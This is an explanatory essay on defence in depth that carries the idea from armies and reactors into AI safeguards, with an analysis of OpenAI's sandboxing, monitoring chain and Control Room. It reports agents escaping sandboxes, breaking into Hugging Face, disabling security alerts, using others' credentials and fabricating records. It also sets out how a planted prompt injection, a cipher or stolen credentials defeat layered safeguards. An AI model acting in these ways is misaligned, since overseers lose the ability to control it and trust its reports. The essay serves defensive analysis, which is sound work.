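# Defence in depth across independent safeguards: losing one and losing all

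## Layered protection: origin and basic terms

Defence in depth means putting several safeguards between a danger and the harm it could do, so that the failure of one does not lead to harm. Engineers use it in nuclear power and aviation, security staff use it in computer networks, and AI developers have adopted it in the past few years. The same arrangement of safeguards can behave in two very different ways, both of which can be seen in an ordinary building.

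An office might have three safeguards: a locked door, an alarm and a night guard. If a burglar picks the lock, the office loses one safeguard, but the alarm still rings, the guard responds and the burglar leaves with nothing. If the burglar instead bribes the guard, who carries the key and knows the alarm code, all three safeguards fail. Counting the safeguards would not reveal this weakness, since there are three in both cases.

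### Armies and reactors

The name comes from military strategy. If a commander puts all his troops on one front line and it breaks, the attacker can get behind those who remain and reach their supplies. Defence in depth spreads the force over successive positions. The defender gives up ground, the attacker takes losses and stretches his supply lines as he advances, and the defender counter-attacks once the advance has lost momentum. At Kursk in 1943, the Red Army wore down a German offensive across several prepared lines, then pushed the front hundreds of miles west.

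Military defence in depth used layers to delay an enemy and wear it down. A layer could do its job even if it fell. The outer ditch of a castle, for example, only had to slow attackers down. The drawback is that people live on the ground the defender gives up, which is why West Germany came to object to NATO plans of this kind.

The nuclear industry borrowed the name but used it to mean protection against accidents and wear, such as pump failures, operator mistakes and corroded pipes. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017) date this borrowing to the 1960s and early 1970s in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*. The main text on the doctrine is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Specialists know it as INSAG-10. According to INSAG-10, designers began with physical barriers between the radioactive material and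 the outside world. A water-cooled reactor typically has four: the fuel material, the metal cladding around it, the closed boundary of the coolant system, and the containment.

Barriers alone were not enough because nothing in the scheme protected them, so engineers added levels of protection to keep them intact. At first there were three levels, covering cautious design, control of day-to-day operation, and safety systems for the accidents that designers had foreseen. After the core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979, studies of severe accidents showed that there is usually substantial time between the first fault and the point where core damage becomes unavoidable, and a prepared crew can use that time. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 drew attention to emergency planning beyond the plant fence. *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017) traces the resulting five-level scheme to a 1988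 IAEA publication.

| Level | Objective | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Conservative design; high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect faults and bring abnormal operation back under control | Control, limiting and protection systems; surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the design allows for | Engineered safety features; accident procedures |
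| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Complementary measures; accident management |
| 5 | Reduce the radiological harm from a large release | Off-site emergency response |

Each level comes into play when the one before it fails, which is very different from the military practice of trading ground for time. The aim is to keep a failure at one level, or even a combination of failures at several, from spreading to the levels behind. The IAEA group named the independence of the levels as a key element in achieving this.

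The group also acknowledged that safeguards cannot always be independent. A fire, flood or earthquake can both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards from one event or shared weakness a common-cause failure. For some events, such as the sudden failure of the steel vessel that holds the reactor core, independent levels of protection may not be feasible. In those cases the group relied on multiple precautions in the choice of materials, periodic inspection and extra design margin. These make a rupture less likely but do not provide another safeguard if one occurs.

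Reviewers who follow the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still work through the scheme's five levels. In another IAEA publication from the same year, the chair of the advisory group called defence in depth a fundamental principle for every type of nuclear installation.

### Swiss cheese, and people who look for the holes

In 1990 the psychologist James Reason, of the University of Manchester, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another, the image most people now associate with layered protection. Every slice has holes that keep changing size and position, and an accident happens when the holes line up for a moment and a hazard passes through them all. Reason was mainly interested in people and organisations. He distinguished active failures, such as a pilot's navigation error, from latent failures, which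 can lie dormant for months. For example, keeping two drugs in similar packaging next to each other in a pharmacy is a latent failure, and a pharmacist who then hands over the wrong one commits an active failure.

The model spread from aviation to hospitals, oil rigs and fire services, and critics have complained that people apply it too broadly and with too little else to support it. Part of the problem is that latent failures are often less random than the diagram suggests. It shows each slice with its own scattered holes, so their alignment looks like bad luck. But a single budget cut that reduces both training and maintenance opens holes in two slices at the same time.

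The drawing also leaves out people who deliberately look for the holes, and information security has to start with them. The US National Security Agency adopted defence in depth as a general approach to protecting computer systems. Practitioners usually sort the layers into physical ones (fences, guards, cameras), technical ones (encryption, authentication, antivirus software) and administrative ones (policies and procedures). An attacker who gets through the network's defences should still meet separate defences in the application. This use returns the idea to its original purpose of resisting an enemy, but the defender is in a worse position than an army, which can retake a hill, because the theft of a file can't be undone.

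A related difficulty arises in guarding nuclear sites against theft and sabotage. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues against treating a site's fences and doors as independent layers in the sense that reactor designers intend. Each helps to detect or delay an intruder, but detection and delay both depend on somebody responding. Without a response force, every fence on the site loses most of its value at once, whereas the cladding around reactor fuel holds in its contents whether or not anyone responds.

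### How the idea reached AI

AI researchers openly borrowed the idea from these fields. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) draws on reactor safety and cybersecurity, and lists similar approaches under other names, including the "web of prevention" in biosecurity and layered schemes in chemical plants and nuclear weapon design.

Layered protection gained international backing in January 2025, when the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that several independent and overlapping layers "may be advisable". Governments began this series of reports after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The report gives the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together cut infections substantially. For AI, the layers would include controls outside the model, such as restrictions on the equipment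 and reagents needed to carry out an attack.

Although the idea has its history in accident prevention, the *International AI Safety Report* presents layering as a way to address malicious use as well as accidents and malfunctions. According to the report, layering falls short against systemic risks, which come from the way AI changes work, institutions and habits. A plausible reason is that safeguards intercept events, and a slow change in how people make decisions offers no particular event to intercept.

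*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the idea to attackers, using the Swiss cheese drawing to illustrate malicious use. Its layers are technical safeguards in the model, identity checks on customers, and legal measures such as mandatory government testing. The identity checks also protect the technical safeguards, much as the levels in a reactor protect the barriers. If a company catches a customer trying to talk the model out of its restrictions, it can close the account, and the customer has to get past the identity check again before another try.

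*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published in November 2025, described layering as something developers were by then already doing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls defence in depth a core principle in risk management and says it "may be needed" to prevent certain harmful outcomes, since individual safeguards have limits. This is not quite an endorsement, because the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The report also keeps the caveat about systemic risks but softens it, saying that layering may play less of a role there.

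The layers on an AI product might be a model trained to refuse harmful requests, separate filters on user inputs and model outputs, and monitors that watch the content. Bengio and colleagues chart developers' own figures for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model will read) on major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. With ten attempts at each model, attackers succeeded less often over time, but the rate was still fairly high. Bengio and colleagues also extend the layering to society at large, with measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but acknowledge that there is little concrete evidence on whether most of these measures work in an AI context.

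These accounts differ on what a layer has to be able to do. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts defence in depth with a "unitary model", the search for a single technique dependable enough to rely on alone, and favours layers because no known technique is that dependable. The layers in its argument are strongly redundant, since each should be enough to ensure safety on its own. The infection example has weaker redundancy. Masks and hand-washing both lower the total risk, but they don't really back each other up, because masks act on what people breathe and hand-washing on what their fingers carry. Somebody who stops washing gets little protection from a mask against what is on their fingers.

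Simply duplicating a safeguard does not provide the stronger kind of redundancy either. *Towards Safe World Models* (October 2026), a paper on AI systems that learn a model of their surroundings, recommends that safeguards rely on partially independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or map does not defeat every layer. Asking for only partial independence is sensible, since safeguards inside one machine will usually share something.

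### Safeguards, layers and losses

Many definitions of defence in depth include independence. Bengio and colleagues define it as multiple layers of independent safeguards, such that others remain in place if one fails. On a strict reading, the other safeguards survive a single failure almost by definition, and the only difficulty is deciding whether a given set of safeguards is independent. Terms that do not assume independence make the subject easier to understand.

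A *safeguard* is any measure that people put in place to prevent, limit or reveal a harmful outcome. The lock prevents, the alarm reveals, and an evacuation plan around a reactor limits. A *layer* is one safeguard counted among several that stand between a hazard and a harm, and the word implies nothing about independence. The lock, the alarm and the guard were three layers on both nights. (Safeguards that work in the same way and depend on the same things make up what can be called a control dimension, and it is quite possible to have many layers and only one of those.)

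A *bypass* is the defeat of one safeguard, whether by attack, error or misconfiguration. Picking a lock and forgetting to turn the key are both bypasses.

*Partial loss* is a state in which some safeguards have failed but at least one that suffices by itself still works. The alarm does not suffice by itself, because it stops nobody. The guard does if he walks the corridors all night and would meet the burglar even without the alarm. But if he sleeps in a back room until the alarm wakes him, the two amount to one safeguard, and cutting the alarm's wire removes both.

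*Total loss* is a state in which at least one route to the harm has no remaining safeguard that can prevent it. A route is one path by which the harm can come about. An office with an unlocked skylight that has no sensor and is away from the guard's rounds is in total loss, however good its front door is. The term describes the state of the protection, so a total loss can exist before any harm has happened; an office with a bribed guard may go unrobbed for weeks. Whether a loss is total also depends on which harm is meant. If the first four levels of protection at a reactor have failed and a large release is under way, evacuation can still spare people much of the radiation dose, but it can't protect the farmland. The loss may therefore still be partial for the people even though it is total for the farmland.

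The nuclear doctrine also restricts operation after a safeguard is lost. The IAEA group wrote that having several elements of defence does not justify continued operation without one of them, and that a plant at power should normally have them all available. A loss can therefore be tolerable, in the sense that no harm follows before someone repairs the gap, and still be a good reason to shut the plant down in the meantime. Whether a loss is tolerable even in this sense depends on the properties of the remaining safeguards as well as their number.

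## When two safeguards are independent

Suppose a company puts ten filters on a chatbot. One looks for questions about explosives, another for stolen card numbers, and so on, but all ten are programs that read the plain text of the conversation. A user who writes in a cipher that the chatbot can decode and the filters can't will get past all ten at once, so the ten layers form a single control dimension.

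Safeguards that work in the same way and all depend on readable text count as one dimension. Whatever defeats one dimension does not help defeat another. You can count layers by listing the safeguards, but to count dimensions you have to work out what each safeguard needs to function and which of them need the same thing.

"Control dimension" is a working term, not an established one. Researchers who study the security of AI agents (systems in which a language model plans and carries out actions with software tools) use "dimension" differently. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe seven design dimensions that measure how flexible an agent is, such as how much outside data it takes in and which tools it can use. They also note that these dimensions are separate as concepts, but the way engineers implement them can make them depend on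 each other. This also applies to control dimensions.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Clawed and Dangerous* that an agent's planning, its memory and its power to run commands often share one trust domain, so whoever controls one of them can reach the others. Safeguards on the memory and on the commands could then fail together.

### Five questions about a pair of safeguards

Nobody can list everything that a safeguard depends on, so the definition is hard to apply directly. Five questions cover the common cases.

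1. Do they read the same evidence? If two monitors work from the same log, anyone who falsifies the log deceives both.
2. Did developers build them from the same model or code? Two filters that use one software library have its bugs in common, and two monitors made from one language model have in common whatever that model learned badly.
3. Do they run on the same infrastructure? A power cut or an expired certificate can stop programs that otherwise have nothing to do with each other.
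4. Can the same person or credential switch them off? This was the trouble with the bribed guard, who had both the key and the alarm code. Where AI agents are involved, the "person" may be the AI itself.
5. Does defeating one reveal how to defeat the other? Picking a lock teaches a burglar nothing about an alarm code. But a phrasing that gets a harmful request past a filter may well work on the model behind it, even if the two run in different buildings.

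A "yes" to any of the five questions identifies an event that could remove both safeguards, but they may still be independent against other events. For example, a power cut would disable two filters in the same data centre, while the second filter might still stop a clever prompt that gets past the first. Five "no" answers don't prove independence, because the questions don't cover events such as a budget cut that reduces the staff behind both safeguards.

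### Layers of protection analysis

Chemical engineers have used a stricter version of this since the 1990s, when their industry developed *layers of protection analysis* (LOPA). *LOPA*, a short guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a simplified form of risk assessment that uses order-of-magnitude estimates and considers one cause-consequence pair at a time. The analyst estimates how often the cause occurs, then reduces that figure for each safeguard that qualifies as an *independent protection layer*.

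According to Primatech, a process safety consultancy, a safeguard must at least be effective, independent and auditable to count as a layer of protection. An effective safeguard prevents the consequence when it works as designed. Analysts measure its dependability by its *probability of failure on demand*, the share of times it fails when needed. An independent safeguard works regardless of what started the accident or whether other layers have failed. A safeguard is auditable if someone can check, from tests and records, that it does what the analysis assumes.

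The calculation is a multiplication:

frequency of harm = frequency of the cause × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

where each PFD is one layer's probability of failure on demand. Take a fuel tank whose level gauge sticks about once in ten years, so that pumping continues after the tank is full. (The numbers here are only illustrative.) An automatic shut-off with its own sensor fails on 1 occasion in 100. An operator who hears an alarm fails to act on 1 in 10. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

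But if the alarm takes its reading from the gauge that stuck, it will not sound in this accident, so the operator's response cannot be counted as a safeguard. The estimate becomes one accident in 1,000 years, ten times as often as before, even though the plant has the same equipment.

Analysts get this wrong in practice. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined the fuel storage industry's own studies of overfilled tanks in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. One issue raised in reviews of such studies was inconsistent treatment of dependence between the initiating event and the protection layers. Primatech also warns that mistakes in qualifying safeguards are common.

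A real safeguard may get no credit for reasons other than dependence. A plant's chart can show eight layers, from cautious process design to the evacuation of the neighbours, and most of them may not qualify for a particular accident. An alarm isn't effective if it leaves the operator no time to act, and a valve isn't auditable if nobody can test it. A safeguard can also count in one scenario but not in another. For example, a low wall around a tank holds back spilled liquid but not a cloud of vapour.

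The rule of no credit for dependent layers is deliberately harsh. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, an article on LOPA's independence assumption, argues for partial credit, since full credit is too optimistic for partly dependent layers and no credit is too pessimistic. Suppose two shut-offs share a sensor, and each fails on 10% of occasions, including the 5% when the sensor fails. Full credit would put their joint failure at 1%, and no credit for the second would put it at 10%. The correct figure is about 5.3%, because the sensor disables both on 5% of occasions and separate faults in the other equipment coincide on roughly another 0.3%. The second shut-off therefore roughly halves the risk, although the designer probably hoped it would cut the risk to a tenth.

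AIChE lists seven core attributes of a protection layer. Besides independence and auditability, they include access security, which is closely related to who can switch a safeguard off, and management of change, since a later modification can undo the independence in the original design. Nothing on the list obviously covers what defeating one safeguard reveals about defeating the next. That's reasonable for a chemical plant, where a hazard such as an overfilling tank involves no adversary who could use that information.

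### AI safeguards by dimension

The table sorts the usual safeguards on an AI system into six provisional dimensions. For each, it lists the main dependencies and one event that alone would remove it.

| Dimension | What it depends on | One event that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's trained behaviour | What the model learned in training, and how far that carries over to new situations | A prompt that talks the model out of its restrictions |
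| Filters on inputs and outputs | Text in a form that the filter can read; examples of similar misuse in its training data | A cipher that the model understands and the filter doesn't |
| Access and identity | Secret credentials; sound checks on who is asking | Theft of an administrator's password |
| Permissions and isolation | Correct settings on machines and networks | A single misconfigured network service |
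| Monitoring and response | Truthful records; a reviewer who notices; the means to stop the system in time | Someone, or the AI itself, turning off the alerts |
| Controls outside the AI system, such as screening of DNA orders | Suppliers who take part; an up-to-date list of dangerous sequences | An order placed with a supplier who doesn't screen |

In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The misconfiguration broke the model's isolation but did not affect monitoring, so the two safeguards were independent against that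 fault.

Credentials are the most likely thing for the rows to share. An administrator's password may allow its holder to widen permissions, turn off a filter and silence an alert, in which case four of the six dimensions depend on one secret. The outside controls are the most separate from the rest. A company that makes DNA doesn't use the AI developer's servers or passwords, and it can refuse a dangerous order however the customer got the design. But DNA screening guards only one route to one type of harm. It can't stop an agent from stealing files, just as the wall around the tank can't stop vapour.

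### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers of protection covering its models from training to release: model alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend), sandboxing (running it in a closed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. An August version had three principles, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* as monitoring, alignment and security measures that limit what a system can reach. OpenAI revised the scheme after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. After that incident, the company concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

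OpenAI uses different layers at different stages. In research, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. Models train with no live internet access, inside sandboxes that restrict their privileges, virtual machines that separate them from the underlying computer, and network barriers around the whole cluster. OpenAI also has its strongest models look for ways out.

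Internal deployment begins when OpenAI employees use a model for practical work. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, they can then give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems. This requires loosening the sandbox, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls remain the main safeguards when the model is released to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage.

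The four layers are therefore never all at full strength together. A model in training has a strong sandbox but doubtful alignment, while a model on an employee's laptop has a weak sandbox but more dependable alignment. OpenAI says it checks at each stage whether the combination is sufficient. That is the right thing to check, but at any stage fewer than four of the layers are dependable.

Of the four safeguards, alignment and monitoring are less independent than they look, because OpenAI judges alignment partly by what the monitors find. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking the monitors' flags during training and using them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. The monitors work from a model's reasoning and actions, and OpenAI acknowledges that they are less useful when a model leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning. If they miss some kind of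 misbehaviour, the model will look better aligned than it is, and OpenAI may relax its sandbox as a result. The overlap is only partial, because the company also runs fixed tests and uses auditor agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Sandboxing is much more independent, since a network barrier works the same way whatever the model writes.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four numbered layers within the monitoring layer: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation. Human responders come after them. The probes are small classifiers that read patterns in a model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the reviewer is an AI model that reads recent conversations, reasoning and tool use, and the investigative agent examines what the reviewer flags.

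This chain of escalation is good for weeding out false alarms and saving computing power, but it gives much less protection against a miss. The investigative agent never sees a case that the reviewer let through, so it can't catch the reviewer's mistakes there. OpenAI partly addresses this problem at the start of the chain by passing on a random 5% of the activity that the probes cleared. (With twenty separate pieces of cleared activity, the chance that at least one is passed on is about 64%.) But the most advanced training runs, and internal use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, skip the probes. For those, everything further along depends on the judgement of one AI reviewer. If that reviewer comes from the same family as the model under review, the answer to the question about shared models is also "yes".

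Control Room is OpenAI's central system for stopping research workloads. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how the monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the task to stop, and the software that runs the models then refuses that task's next request. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest delay between a decision to intervene and the end of a model's output. Relying on one system to stop so many workloads would normally count against independence, but OpenAI's engineers made Control Room fail closed. If it breaks down, or if somebody disables or tampers with it, the software refuses every request under Control Room's control until service returns, so the models stop when the protection is lost.

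Control Room acts only when someone or something gives the order, so if the monitors detect nothing, it does nothing. Like an alarm and a guard who sleeps until it wakes him, the monitors and Control Room amount to one safeguard.

OpenAI has disclosed that an agent disabled security alerts because it took a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to cover monitoring notifications. OpenAI also reports that auditing found models that used other people's credentials to finish their tasks. The agent that disabled the alerts was apparently trying to follow instructions, so an AI doesn't need hostile aims to remove a safeguard that it has the power to remove. OpenAI's September guidelines on training recommend keeping transcripts in write-once storage, where an agent can't alter them later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

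Those guidelines also bear on whether defeating one safeguard reveals how to defeat another. They advise against showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to the automated graders that score its work during training. If the graders saw it, the model could earn a better score by writing reasoning that looks innocent while behaving as before. In doing so, it would learn how to get past the monitor, so a failure in alignment training would also cause a failure in monitoring.

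Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this, though LOPA requires safeguards to be auditable. On 16 November OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Access to Slack matters because employees' conversations are probably where an assessor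 would learn whether two supposedly separate systems use the same password.

### Three hard cases

The definition gives less tidy results for some arrangements that developers might well use.

The first is a monitor built from the model it watches. A developer instructs a second copy of the model to look for misconduct in a transcript of everything the first copy does. This looks like one dimension, since the copies share the same training and any gaps it left. If training left the model unable to recognize that a certain action is harmful, the monitor will probably approve that action. Hidden instructions in a web page that fool the working copy may also fool the monitor when it reads the transcript.

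The copy can still be useful as a monitor. Over many hours, the working copy may lose track of a restriction, or a user may press it into a bad compromise. A fresh copy with a narrower job could easily catch either mistake. The monitor therefore gives some protection against mistakes that arise during a task, but very little against faults from training. Researchers can measure how much the errors of related models coincide. Showing the monitor only the first copy's actions, and not its explanations, would remove part of the shared evidence. It would also prepare for a time when reading a model's reasoning is less effective. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised the concern that this may happen as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out.

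Two filters from different companies, trained on similar data, have almost the opposite pattern. They have different code, servers and administrators, so an outage or a stolen password at one company leaves the other's filter running. But their training data may have the same gaps. If it contains hardly any text in Yoruba, for example, a request in Yoruba may get through both. An attacker who beats the first filter also has a good reason to try the same wording on the second. The filters therefore work as two separate safeguards against accidents and break-ins, but as something closer to one against cleverly worded requests. A buyer who wants protection against such requests would do better to add a safeguard that doesn't depend on wording, such as a limit on what the AI has permission to do.

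A human approver may see only the AI's summary. For example, an agent proposes to delete some old files, describes them as unused backups, and waits for a person to click "approve". The person is built differently from the AI, does not run on a server, and can work for a different employer, so the approver does very well on four of the questions. But all of the approver's evidence comes from the system being checked. If the description is wrong, even a careful person will approve the deletion.

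OpenAI's auditors have found models fabricating replacement records without telling the user, so a false summary is a realistic possibility. It would repeat the failure of the stuck gauge, where the operator was willing to stop the pump but the screen showed nothing wrong. LOPA's rules against dependent failures apply to operators' actions as well as to equipment (HSL 2016, a presentation from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory). The approver could earn credit as a safeguard if the screen showed the actual command and a list of the files, taken directly from the computer by software that the agent can't alter, and if the approver had enough time to read them.

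## The argument that one surviving safeguard is enough

An approver who sees the real command can stop a bad deletion even if every other safeguard on the agent has already failed. The argument for layered protection generalises from cases like this. Call a safeguard *sufficient* if it can prevent the harm in question, in time, with no help from the others. The argument has three premises:

1. On each route, the harm happens only if every sufficient safeguard there fails.
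2. Each realistic attack leaves at least one control dimension undefeated on each route.
3. Whatever survives on a route is sufficient by itself, in time.

Therefore a bypass of one safeguard is a partial loss, and the harm does not follow. (A realistic attack is one within the skill, access, money and time that the defender has reason to expect.)

The claim that harm requires every sufficient safeguard to fail is nearly true by definition, since a safeguard that works and still lets the harm through was never sufficient. It can still be false of a real system if someone has mapped the routes to harm incorrectly. For example, a guard on the ground floor doesn't block entry through the skylight, even if the building's plan shows the guard on that route. Harm may also come by a route that nobody listed, in which case the argument holds for the listed routes but not for the whole system.

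The claim that something survives each attack is false if a single event defeats every safeguard on a route, as bribing the guard did. But it can be true even if a different safeguard survives each time. An encrypted message may get past a filter without changing an agent's permissions, while a wrong setting may undo the permissions but leave the filter working. Neither safeguard withstands everything, but the defender only needs one of them to work each time.

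One surviving safeguard is not enough if it is too weak, too slow, or dependent on something that has failed. An office alarm still sounds after a burglar picks the lock, but it may not stop the burglar if the guard who should respond is off sick.

To apply the *survival test*, an analyst checks that, for each realistic attack, at least one sufficient control dimension still holds on every route. If one route has a gap, the whole system fails the test. OpenAI tells businesses that permissions must keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned, which is a rule of this kind for a single pair of safeguards. The IAEA's aim for reactors is that even failures at several levels should not lead to harm, provided operators apply defence in depth properly. The three premises cover much of what "properly" requires.

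### Fault trees and attack trees

Engineers draw this logic as a *fault tree*. They put the event they want to avoid at the top and work down through its causes, which are joined by gates. An AND gate means that every cause below it must occur for the event above it to happen, while an OR gate means that any one cause is enough. The safeguards on one route go under an AND gate because an attacker has to defeat them all, and the routes go under an OR gate because an attacker needs only one.

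Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, give a small example from a reactor's water supply, with one valve and two pumps side by side. The reactor gets no water if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail:

no water = V + (P₁ · P₂)

The plus sign means "or" and the dot means "and". This system has two *minimal cut sets*, which are combinations of failures that cause the event at the top only if every failure in the combination occurs. One is the failure of the valve, and the other is the failure of both pumps.

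Adding a third pump would bring the system to four parts, but the valve could still cut off the water by failing alone. Adding a second valve beside the first would also bring it to four parts, and no single failure could then cut off the water. The size of the smallest cut set therefore matters more than the number of parts or safeguards. Vesely and colleagues rank cut sets by size because the chance of a joint failure usually drops steeply with each extra member. They point out that a common design rule, which forbids letting one component's failure bring down the whole system, amounts to a ban on cut sets with one member.

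In *Attack Trees*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (1999) put an attacker's goal at the top of the tree instead of a fault. In his example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging for a bad installation that makes it easy to open later. To eavesdrop on the combination, the thief has to both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud. If each step has a price, an AND node costs the sum of its steps and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest option.

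Strengthening one route raises the price of an attack at most to that of the next cheapest route. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the price of getting into the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably because hiring thugs to threaten him is now cheaper. Schneier also warned that whoever draws the tree may have forgotten an attack, and advised giving it to someone else to add to, over several months if necessary.

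Even the size of the smallest cut set can be misleading, because ranking cut sets by size makes sense only if their members fail independently. Adding up the prices at an AND node likewise assumes that the thief has to pay for each step separately. Vesely and colleagues give the examples of an operator who miscalibrates all the sensors and a broken steam line that disables every instrument in a control panel. A single such event could make all five sensors in a cut set fail. To find such cut sets, they label each component with its manufacturer, location, sensitivity to floods and so on, then look for cut sets whose members all share a label, because a cause that affects only some of the members can't bring about the top event by itself.

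Analysts can easily miss a large cut set whose members share a weakness, such as six safeguards that depend on one password. Computing time rises sharply with the size of the sets, so analysts often list only those with one, two or perhaps three members and look for larger ones selectively. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026) recommends cut sets for finding a system's vulnerabilities but notes that software still can't generate all of them for complicated trees.

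### Five safeguards and a file upload

Suppose a company's support agent reads customer records so that it can answer customers' messages. The records could leak in three ways. The agent could send them over the network to an outside web address, put them in an e-mail, or attach them to a file-upload feature that passes documents to an outside storage service. The company has five safeguards:

- refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests to give out records;
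- an input filter, which screens incoming text for planted instructions;
- a network allowlist, which blocks any address not on an approved list (the storage service is on the list);
- human approval of every outgoing e-mail;
- monitoring, which stops the agent ten minutes after suspicious activity begins.

A leak takes seconds, so the monitoring can't prevent one. We can assume for now that each of the other four safeguards can prevent leaks on the routes it covers.

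| Route | Minimal cut set |
|---|---|
| Network | Refusal training, input filter, allowlist |
| E-mail | Refusal training, input filter, human approval |
| File upload | Refusal training, input filter |

The upload route has the smallest cut set, and it also determines the result for the system as a whole. Write R for a failure of refusal training, F for the filter, N for the network allowlist and H for human approval. Then:

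leak = (R · F · N) + (R · F · H) + (R · F) = R · F

The two longer combinations disappear because they are no longer minimal. Once two of the company's five safeguards, refusal training and the filter, have failed, records can leave by upload even if the other safeguards work. The allowlist and the approver still help if the agent sends a record to the wrong web address or e-mail account by mistake, but an attacker can choose to use the upload instead.

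Suppose an attacker sends customer support a message with a hidden instruction telling the agent to save the customer list to a shared folder that the attacker can open. The instruction is worded like routine office work, so the filter lets it through and the model follows it. The allowlist would still have blocked an unknown web address, and a person would still have had to approve an e-mail, but no safeguard is left on the upload route, so the system fails the survival test.

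Suppose a thief steals the credential for an administrator account that can switch off the filter, edit the allowlist, appoint approvers and silence the monitoring, but can't retrain or replace the model. Refusal training then survives on all three routes, so each route nominally still has a safeguard. But the thief can now give orders as the company's administrator, and a model that refuses strangers may well carry out an order to export the records to a new backup provider, because the order looks like legitimate work.

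| Route | What holds after the planted instruction | What holds after the stolen credential |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Allowlist | Refusal training, probably not sufficient |
| E-mail | Human approval | Refusal training, probably not sufficient |
| File upload | Nothing | Refusal training, probably not sufficient |

The thief may not need the agent, because an administrator can often open the customer database directly. The tree, which started from what the agent could do, doesn't include that route, and refusal training can't block it.

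The company would do better to restrict the upload feature to its own storage, out of the attacker's reach, than to buy three more input filters. The extra filters would give it eight safeguards and increase its smallest cut set from two members to five, but all four input filters might let the same message through, like the ten chatbot filters. Restricting uploads adds only one safeguard, and the planted instruction would no longer get records out by any of the three routes. Removing the upload feature would achieve the same without adding a safeguard. Neither change to the upload feature does much about the stolen credential if the same account controls the upload settings.

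### Two keys, single failures and two barriers

The usual remedy for a credential with too much power is to split it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), calling it *separation of privilege*. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one because different people can keep the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes use this principle, as do nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

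When two keys are required, each keyholder can stop the other from acting dishonestly. If two administrators had to approve any change to the filter, the allowlist or the list of approvers, a thief with one password could not change them. But legitimate users also need both keys, so they may be tempted to keep them in the same drawer. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that all users share and depend on, since a mistake in one can harm everyone. The same advice applies to an account that controls several safeguards.

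Nuclear engineers have a comparable rule, the *single-failure criterion*, which requires a safety system to still do its job after any one failure within it. US regulations count failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure, so a designer can't treat two pumps as separate if one broken pipe would disable both. The regulations also require a plant to have one electricity supply on site and another from outside, each with enough capacity to keep the reactor safe when the other isn't working.

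The single-failure criterion doesn't identify which components will fail together. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item C-13* records a concern that began with identical components exposed to the same conditions. It later grew to include sensors shared by control and protection systems, and failures that cause further failures. The criterion can't predict the consequences or probabilities of these multiple failures, so an engineer has to find the connection between them before applying it.

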